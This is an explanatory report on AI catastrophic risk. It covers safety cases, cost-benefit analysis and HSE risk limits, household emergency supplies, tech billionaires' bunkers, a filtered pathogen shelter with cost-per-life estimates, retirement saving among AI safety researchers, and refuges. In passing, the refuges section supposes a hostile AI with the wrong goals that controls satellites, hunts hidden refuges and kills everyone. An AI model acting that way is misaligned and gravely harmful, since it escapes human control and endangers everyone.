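A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer starts with a main claim, such as "releasing this model will not raise the yearly chance of a $1 billion cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points". The developer then breaks that claim into smaller ones: that analysts have found the main routes to such an attack, that safeguards block most of the help the model could give, and that staff would notice and stop repeated attempts. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, such as test results or records of attempted misuse.

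Murray and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to use safety cases. A risk model can supply evidence for a safety case's claims about routes to harm and their probabilities. Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because someone arguing for one conclusion may never look for scenarios outside the argument.

A safety case that rests on many claims also needs very strong evidence for each one. If there are ten independent claims and the developer is 99% sure of each, it can be only about 90% sure that all ten are true. To be 99% sure of all ten, it would need to be 99.9% sure of each.

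Touzet and colleagues propose that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with preset limits before certifying a system for release. The NRC works in a similar way when a nuclear company asks to change the terms of its licence. The company submits its analysis, but NRC staff make their own judgement about the whole application. The more a decision relies on a probabilistic assessment, the more rigorous the NRC expects that assessment to be.

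Touzet and colleagues also find that every safety-critical industry they studied combines probabilities with firm guarantees, such as the aviation rule about single failures. AI developers can offer few such guarantees, so Touzet and colleagues want more research into AI systems whose safety can be verified.

### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Cost-benefit analysis compares the cost of a precaution with the value of the harm it would prevent, rather than setting a fixed limit on risk. For example, if a catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, a US government programme that reduces its probability by 1 in 100,000 lowers each American's chance of dying by 1 in a million. At $10 million per prevented death, roughly the value that US agencies use, that reduction is worth $10 per person, or $3.4 billion for 340 million people.

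A programme that cost $1 billion would therefore be worth the money, even without counting deaths abroad, economic losses or future generations. It would break even if it reduced the probability by only about 1 in 340,000. However, nobody can measure such a small change in the risk of an unprecedented event, so an official could justify almost any programme by assuming a slightly larger effect.

The calculation must also include the benefits people lose because of the precaution. If a rule delayed AI products worth $100 billion to the public, it would need to cut the risk by about 1 in 3,400 to be justified. People who expect AI to produce new medicines quickly would estimate a much larger loss from delay, including lost lives. HSE deliberately favours safety in such comparisons. It can require a company to pay for a precaution that costs somewhat more than it is worth, provided the cost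 is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

### Risks that people did not accept

Cost-benefit analysis can justify a very large risk if the expected benefits are larger still. HSE holds that some risks are too high for society to accept whatever the benefits, so its framework includes an upper limit. Its limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Critics of AI companies can similarly argue that investors and customers choose to take part, but a global catastrophe would also kill people who never used AI and had no say in its development.

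Developers can reply that nobody asks everyone's permission before introducing a new technology, and that people who never buy an AI product may still benefit from cheaper goods or better medicine. HSE also accepts that society may impose some risk on people in the public interest. But HSE is a public authority and sets its limits after consultation, whereas an AI company that judges its own risk acceptable profits from that decision.

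A regulator that took the earlier forecasts at face value could also compare them with HSE's limits for individuals. The table makes this comparison by spreading each forecast evenly over the years to 2100 and assuming that the catastrophe would kill everyone.

| Forecast | Chance of death per person per year | HSE region |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned group, 20% | 1 in 350 | Unacceptable |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | 1 in 2,600 | Unacceptable |
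| Tournament's superforecasters, 0.38% | 1 in 20,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |
| Sceptical group, 0.12% | 1 in 65,000 | Tolerable if as low as reasonably practicable |

HSE designed these limits for risks that engineers can estimate much more reliably, and the forecasts cover the whole AI industry rather than one company. Even so, the sceptical group's figure is about 15 times higher than the level HSE considers broadly acceptable. Under HSE's rules, developers should still take every reasonably practicable precaution if the risk is as low as the sceptics estimate. If it is as high as the AI experts estimate, the rules would not allow the industry to continue in its present form, however large its benefits.

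## Against which scenarios would individual preparation help?

*When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concludes that preparation is worthwhile only when things go badly wrong but a household can still protect itself. Stored food wouldn't help if AI killed everyone, and nobody would need it if life carried on as usual. The post gives AI-enabled pandemics and cyberattacks as the likeliest cases in between. People who don't want to rely on regulators or official plans have stored water, bought bunkers, moved abroad, changed how they save, or taken jobs that might reduce the danger.

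### Supplies for a few days

Governments advise households to store supplies for emergencies of many kinds, most of which have nothing to do with AI.

| Source of the advice | What households should store | Emergencies in mind |
|---|---|---|
| UK government's Prepare website (2024) | At least 2.5–3 litres of drinking water per person per day, or 10 litres to allow for cooking and washing, plus tinned food, a torch and a radio | Power cuts, floods and similar disruption |
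| EU preparedness strategy (2025) | Enough to manage for at least 72 hours | Natural disasters, cyberattacks, pandemics, armed attack |
| Sweden's brochure *In case of crisis or war* (2024) | Enough to manage at home for at least a week | War, terrorism, cyberattacks, extreme weather |
| US government's Ready website | A gallon (3.8 litres) of water per person per day, and food, for several days | Storms, earthquakes, power cuts |

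A family of four needs to store 84 litres of drinking water to have three litres each per day for a week. Officials advise households to store water partly for the sake of other people, because rescue workers can reach a disabled neighbour sooner if everyone else on the street can manage alone.

In the outage example, the whole region lost power in about 1 year in 1,800, and in three-quarters of those cases engineers restored it within a week. A week's supplies would therefore last through most such outages and help at the start of the rest. Few people would buy supplies for that risk alone, but the same water and torches are useful in storms and in ordinary faults such as the one that left most of Spain and Portugal without electricity for much of a day in April 2025.

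It is unclear how many households follow the advice. About half of US adults in a 2023 survey by the Federal Emergency Management Agency thought they were prepared for a disaster, but people can feel prepared without having stored anything. In a 2016 article in the *American Journal of Public Health*, Tara Heagele found no good evidence that disaster kits improve outcomes for the people who own them. Kits may still help, but their effect is hard to measure. Researchers can't easily run a trial that gives kits to half a town before a disaster, and a simple comparison can mislead because people who own kits may also be richer or healthier than those who don't. The argument for storing water is mostly common sense, which is probably enough for something so cheap.

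Preparing for a specific disaster is harder to justify than preparing for emergencies in general. *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* gives the example of a tornado shelter in a cellar, which is no use in a flood. Its author cannot predict how a sudden leap in AI would affect a household, so favours food, water, blankets and torches, which help in many emergencies. The Effective Altruism Forum post suggests spending about a week and a few hundred pounds on becoming more resilient, then returning to work on preventing disasters.

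### Bunkers and second homes

Many stories about bunkers in the technology industry concern remarks, plans or purchases whose purpose is disputed. The best-known remark comes from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. According to a book by the journalist Karen Hao, he told colleagues in 2023 that they would "definitely" build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human intelligence. According to Fortune (2025), he thought the scientists would need protection because governments everywhere would want the technology, so in this account he was worried about what people would do to get it. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* notes that it is unclear whom he meant by "we", and neither report describes a bunker that OpenAI built.

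Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has an underground space of about 5,000 square feet at his estate in Hawaii. Wired reported that it would have its own energy and food supplies. Zuckerberg told an interviewer that it was not a doomsday bunker and was "like a basement". There is good evidence that the space exists, but its connection with AI is speculation.

Harrison Dupré (2025), in *Numerous Billionaires Preparing for End of Society*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, listing his own preparations in 2016: guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, gas masks and land in California that he could fly to. She presents these as resources for a disaster caused by AI, but most would be more useful in a war or a pandemic. The list also includes potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. The 2016 list does not show what he owns now.

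Relocation leaves better records because buyers need permits and passports. The investor Peter Thiel became a citizen of New Zealand in 2011 after spending only 12 days there, according to Bluewin's *Wie sich die Tech-Milliardäre auf den Weltuntergang vorbereiten*. The local council later rejected his plan for a 24-guest lodge beside Lake Wanaka, saying it would spoil the landscape. He has since paid $12 million for a house in Buenos Aires. Bluewin describes the house as a refuge in case the world collapses, but rich people also buy houses abroad for tax, business or pleasure.

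This ambiguity affects the most quoted statistic on the subject. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, guessed that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires have some form of "apocalypse insurance", which included discreet houses abroad as well as bunkers. More recently, The Korea Daily's *AI developers resigning* (2026) mentions only people looking for remote land, including some unnamed Anthropic employees, although its headline refers to technology workers buying bunkers.

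Companies that sell shelters make the largest claims about demand. Ron Hubbard of Atlas Survival Shelters told Fortune (2024) that his bunkers are suitable for everything from tornadoes to pandemics and cost from $20,000 to many millions. He also said that four callers bought one on the day Russia first used a new kind of ballistic missile against Ukraine, apparently in response to the war. According to Exame's *Como os bilionários da tecnologia estão se preparando* (2026), the Czech firm Oppidum offers a basic model from €7.5 million, and an American company has announced a $300 million underground club for 625 members. Some manufacturers have reported surges in demand of up to 1,000%, but the percentage means little without the number of sales, since a company that usually received two orders a month would need only 22 to report such a surge.

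### Which measures suit which scenarios

In the table, "harm" means a measure could reduce the harm to the household, and "chance" means it could make the event less likely.

| Scenario | A week's supplies | Sealed shelter with its own air, water and power | Move to a remote area | Accessible savings | Work or donations for prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure outage | Harm | Harm | Harm, if the new home has its own power and water | Harm, slightly | Chance |
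| Engineered pandemic | Harm, slightly | Harm | Harm, if the household moves in time | Harm, by making it easier to stay at home | Chance |
| Loss of income | Harm, slightly | Neither | Harm, if living there is cheaper | Harm | Chance |
| Gradual loss of control | Neither | Neither | Neither | Harm, if property rights survive | Chance |
| Extinction | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither | Chance |

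The same purchase can help in one scenario and leave a household worse off in another. A family that spends its savings on a shelter is better protected from a pathogen but has less money if AI takes over its members' jobs. Living in the mountains may be safer during a pandemic but make it harder to reach a hospital in normal times.

Moving abroad would do little against gradual loss of control, because firms and governments there would face the same pressure to replace workers with AI. Savings would help if people lost their wages to AI but kept their property. They would be worth little if whoever controlled the AI could change the rules of ownership.

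The last column lists possible effects, and one person would normally change the chance of any of these events only by a tiny amount. Such work can also fail or backfire. For instance, a researcher might improve a safety method that developers then use to justify releasing a more dangerous model.

### A shelter against pathogens

Ulrik Horn founded a company to make home shelters, which he designed to protect people from "mirror" bacteria. These would consist of mirror images of the molecules in ordinary organisms, so immune systems might fail to recognise them. Nobody has made such bacteria, and Horn mainly fears terrorists or a laboratory accident. An AI model that helped people design organisms could make either more likely.

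The shelter is a plastic tent that stands inside a garage or large room. A fan blows air in through several filters in a row and keeps the pressure higher inside than outside, so air leaks outwards. The tent has to be indoors because a strong gust of wind could overcome this pressure and force particles in.

Horn works out how good the filters must be from the amount of air people need. He allows 40 cubic metres per person per day, or about 58,000 cubic metres a year for four people, which he rounds up to 100,000. The worst dust storms on record contained about 10 million microbes per cubic metre. At that concentration, the filters would face about a trillion (10^12) microbes in a year. Horn assumes that a single microbe could kill everyone inside and wants no more than a 1% chance that any gets through. The filters can therefore let through no more than 1 microbe in 10^14.

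One filter of the type Horn describes lets through 1 particle in 2,000. If the filters work independently, four in a row let through 1 in 16 trillion, which falls just short of his target, and five let through 1 in 32,000 trillion. Tests from the Cold War, when plants that handled plutonium used filters in series, are less reassuring, with 1 particle in a trillion getting through on average and 1 in 10 billion at worst. On Horn's assumptions, about one microbe would get in at the average rate and about 100 at the worst. He is fairly certain that the method can reach his target, but these results do not yet prove it.

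Air may also be the easier part of the problem. The occupants would have to get rid of up to 50 litres of waste a day without letting anything flow back. Anyone who went outside would wear a suit far less protective than the tent and need decontamination on return. Nobody knows how well families would cope with months in a small tent, or can test that in the disaster Horn designed it for. He himself thinks most effort should go into preventing such bacteria from being made.

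### What the shelter costs per life saved

In December 2024 Horn expected the first version to sell for $39,000 and hold up to four people. The price covers the tent, filters, water treatment and waste system. An independent power supply would add about $12,000 in a sunny place, and food would cost $1,200 per person per year.

Suppose there is a 1% chance, during the shelter's life, of a disaster in which it would help, and that it would then raise each occupant's chance of survival by 10 percentage points. The shelter therefore raises each person's chance of survival by 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000. With one occupant, it costs $39,000 / 0.001 = $39 million per expected life saved. With four, it costs a quarter as much, $9.75 million.

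| Assumptions | Total cost | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| One occupant, basic shelter | $39,000 | $39 million |
| Four occupants, basic shelter | $39,000 | $9.75 million |
| Four occupants, with power and a year's food | $55,800 | $14 million |
| The same, but the disaster has a 0.1% chance | $55,800 | $140 million |
| The same, with a 1% chance but a 50-point gain in survival | $55,800 | $2.8 million |

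The US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $13.7 million in 2024. By that standard, the basic shelter is poor value for one person and reasonable for four. A shelter with power and food costs slightly more than it is worth, even for four people. These results depend mostly on two poorly known inputs, either of which could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

The full price matters less if the household would use some of the equipment anyway. Solar panels reduce electricity bills, the household can eat the stored food, and Horn suggests the tent could serve as a guest room. In an emergency, a government might also produce simpler versions cheaply. Horn estimates that the materials for a larger six-person unit, with power, food and equipment for going outside, would cost $46,400, or about $7,700 per person. On the same illustrative assumptions, the cost would be $7.7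 million per life saved.

A household can also try cheaper options first. Suppose $500 of masks, medicine and food let four people stay at home during the worst weeks of a pandemic. If this raised their chance of survival by only one percentage point, the cost per expected life saved would be $1.25 million. These supplies would do little against a pathogen that stayed in the environment for years, but a more familiar kind of severe pandemic is probably more likely.

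### Saving for a retirement that may not come

Few people have shelters, but almost every worker has to decide how much to save. In late 2026 Business Insider asked six people who work on AI safety how they manage their money. The table gives their answers as summarised in Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* and Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*.

| Person | Estimated risk from AI | Retirement saving |
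|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, University of Louisville | 99.9% for extinction within a century, unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as possible |
| Zvi Mowshowitz, Balsa Research | About 70% for catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Over 50% for extinction within a decade | Stopped contributing |
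| David Krueger, Evitable | Over 50% for extinction, perhaps within five years | Spends no time on planning |
| Adam Gleave, FAR.AI | 15% for catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more than before |
| Andreas Kirsch, formerly of Google DeepMind | Extinction possible; a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 quite likely within five years without precautions | Unchanged |

Yampolskiy and Soares may expect a similar danger in the near future, yet they have made different choices about saving. If Yampolskiy's risk is spread evenly over the century, it comes to about 6.7% a year, almost exactly the rate implied by a 50% risk over ten years. He saves as much as he can because he would rather not be poor if he survives. Soares saves nothing for retirement, and told an interviewer that he had not paid into his 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, for a decade. IBTimes UK's *AI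 Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* describes this as his personal assessment of the risk, not a claim that savings will become worthless.

Under a more moderate estimate of the risk, saving keeps most of its value. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of a catastrophe that would make savings useless. The chance of reaching year 30 without one is 0.99^30, or about 74%. If someone invests $1,000 and earns 4% a year after inflation, it grows to about $3,240 by then, or about $2,400 on average after counting the cases where it becomes worthless. This is equivalent to earning slightly less than 3% a year instead of 4%, and few people would stop saving for retirement because of that difference.

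At 6.7% a year, the chance of reaching year 30 is only about 12.5%, and the average falls to about $405, so spending the money now looks better. But if the same 50% risk fell entirely within the first ten years and then ended, the average would be about $1,620. The decision therefore depends on whether the danger would end after the next decade.

A dollar would be more useful in some futures than in others, which these averages don't account for. Elon Musk predicts such abundance that retirement savings "won't matter", To Vima reports. Gleave, by contrast, saves more because he fears that AI will make it hard for him to earn a living. Suppose an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone who is ten times richer, and three times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a third. The next table combines these values with the 74% chance of avoiding catastrophe. An ordinary future is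 one in which incomes stay much as they are.

| Futures, if there is no catastrophe | Expected value of a dollar in year 30 |
|---|---|
| Certain to be ordinary | 0.74 |
| 60% ordinary, 20% abundance, 20% job loss | 0.90 |
| 20% ordinary, 70% abundance, 10% job loss | 0.42 |
| Certain abundance | 0.07 |

Someone who is sure of abundance has a much stronger reason to stop saving than someone who expects a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. Even a fairly small chance of losing one's income can outweigh that catastrophe risk in the decision to save. Dagens PS reports a further objection to Musk from Olivia Mitchell of the Wharton School's pension research centre, who says greater wealth from AI is no guarantee that everyone will share in it. Average wealth could rise tenfold while a particular saver became poorer.

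People who expect upheaval also have to choose where to keep their money. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, said he was not paying into a 401(k) because he wanted money he could reach quickly. Anyone who does the same could miss out on employer contributions. If an employer adds $500 to a worker's $1,000 contribution, $1,350 remains before income tax, even after the usual 10% penalty for early withdrawal. However, the worker might have to wait for the money in an emergency.

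Gleave has kept about half his investments in global stock index funds and put some of the rest into companies that could profit from AI. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on those shares but to have many years of wages to make up the loss. The shares partly insure him against losing his job to AI, if the companies he chose do profit and he can still sell the shares.

Marketplace also interviewed Anton Korinek, an economist who studies AI, and his wife Sharon. The couple had stopped saving for their children's university education and were taking more expensive holidays. This decision would be hard to reverse if universities still mattered in fifteen years. People who save too little may be poor for decades if the world continues, which is a greater loss than the holidays they would miss by saving too much before it ends.

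### One household or a whole population

The shelter calculation is very different for a government, which would need 85 million basic shelters to provide one for every four Americans, at a cost of $3.3 trillion. On the same illustrative assumptions, the shelters would save 340,000 lives on average. Reducing the chance of the disaster from 1% to 0.8% would save just as many, if the disaster would otherwise kill half the population. A government could try to do this by requiring companies that make DNA to check their customers' orders, or by restricting models that help with dangerous biology. Even a very expensive programme of this kind would cost far less than $3.3 trillion.

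A family cannot change the law, but it could give its $39,000 to an organisation working on prevention. The donation would save as many expected lives as the four-person shelter if it reduced the chance of the disaster by about 1 in 40 billion, but almost all of the benefit would go to strangers. The shelter improves each family member's chance of survival by 1 in 1,000, while the donation improves it by a tiny fraction of that. Because parents care most about their own children, they can prefer the shelter without being wrong about the risk. A donor also could not check whether the money had reduced the probability by 1 in 40 billion, 1 in 40 million or not at all.

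Some people have contributed more than money to prevention. Krueger turned down well-paid jobs in the AI industry, and in 2022 Joshua Clymer took leave from his degree at Columbia University and spent part of that time at the Center for AI Safety. Clymer also expected AI to replace most jobs within two decades, so he had both self-interested and altruistic reasons for taking leave.

Individuals may also have good reasons to prepare for events that official registers omit. The UK register covers at most the next five years and excludes highly unlikely extremes, but a 30-year-old may be planning for the next 50 years. Some risks, however, can be reduced only by institutions. No household can make a power company's control systems safer, and a country that relied on private preparation would leave out everyone who rents a small flat or lives from one pay cheque to the next.

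Governments can also provide physical protection as a public service. Finland has around 50,000 civil defence shelters with room for some 4.8 million people, most of its population. It built them for war, however, and ordinary bomb shelters lack Horn's level of filtration. Horn says his company models itself on the Nordic shelters and wants to avoid the marketing style of survivalist suppliers.

### Refuges for rebuilding

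Unlike a family shelter, a refuge is meant to help enough people, with the right skills and supplies, survive a catastrophe and rebuild a society. In a 2015 article in *Futures*, Nick Beckstead doubted that purpose-built refuges would add much. In most of the scenarios he considered, either plenty of people would survive without one or the catastrophe would reach the refuge too. Submarines, government bunkers and isolated communities already provide some of the same protection.

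Islands may be a cheaper alternative. In a 2020 article in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson compared island nations as refuges from an extreme pandemic, based on characteristics such as population, food, energy and isolation. They ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. A whole country can preserve far more skills than a bunker can, but it has to close its borders before the disease arrives.

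Suppose there is a 1% chance of a severe pandemic, a 1 in 20 chance that nobody would survive such a pandemic without a refuge, and a 50% chance that a refuge would work. Building one would lower the chance of extinction from 0.05% to 0.025%. A government that counted only the lives directly saved, perhaps a few hundred, would see the refuge as very poor value. Someone who agrees with Derek Parfit that extinction is far worse than near-extinction could think it well worth building.

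The case is weaker if the danger is a hostile AI. Unlike a virus, an AI that controlled satellites and communications could search for a hidden refuge, and the occupants would eventually have to come out into a world it still ruled. The Effective Altruism Forum post also says that even the most luxurious private bunker would not help if an AI with the wrong goals set out to kill everyone.

Foundations linked to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX discussed buying the Pacific island nation of Nauru and building shelters there for an event that killed between 50% and 99.99% of humanity, according to 2023 court filings reported by The Korea Daily. The plan never went ahead.

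### Fairness and false security

Private escape plans strike many people as unfair. The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017) reports that Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, asks wealthy people who fear a popular revolt how much they have given to their local homeless shelter. The objection is stronger when the person with the escape plan is helping to create the danger, because an AI executive who expects to be safe in a bunker may be more willing to take risks with everyone else's lives.

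Nobody has shown that bunker owners in the industry behave this way, and those who expect extinction have no reason to think a bunker would save them. But a bunker could still influence someone who overestimated the protection it offers. Modest supplies do not raise the same problem, and a family that buys water in an ordinary week avoids taking it from its neighbours during a shortage.

Elaborate shelters can also fail because of the people in them. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff describes a meeting with five very rich men who asked him where to go and how long to plan to survive without help. According to Bluewin, they also asked how to keep armed guards loyal once money had lost its value, and considered securing the food with combination locks that only they could open. A former bodyguard of one billionaire told a BBC journalist that,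 in a real disaster, his team would first get rid of their employer and then take the bunker. This is a single anecdote, but an employer who can no longer pay his guards does depend on their goodwill.

Rushkoff told The Independent that successful preparation is "a team sport". Neighbours can share a generator and look after one another's children, and a nurse or an electrician who lives nearby may be more useful than another month of food. But sharing spreads infection, so the best plan for a blackout could be a bad one for a pandemic.

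Vivid stories can also lead people to prepare for the wrong disaster. Pearls and Irritations' *Why billionaires building doomsday bunkers can’t predict the next global catastrophe* draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work to argue that nuclear war and AI annihilation feel likely because they are easy to picture. A vivid danger may still be probable, but its vividness is a reason to check a purchase against less dramatic possibilities. For example, a household with a $39,000 tent and no emergency savings is badly prepared for someone losing a job.
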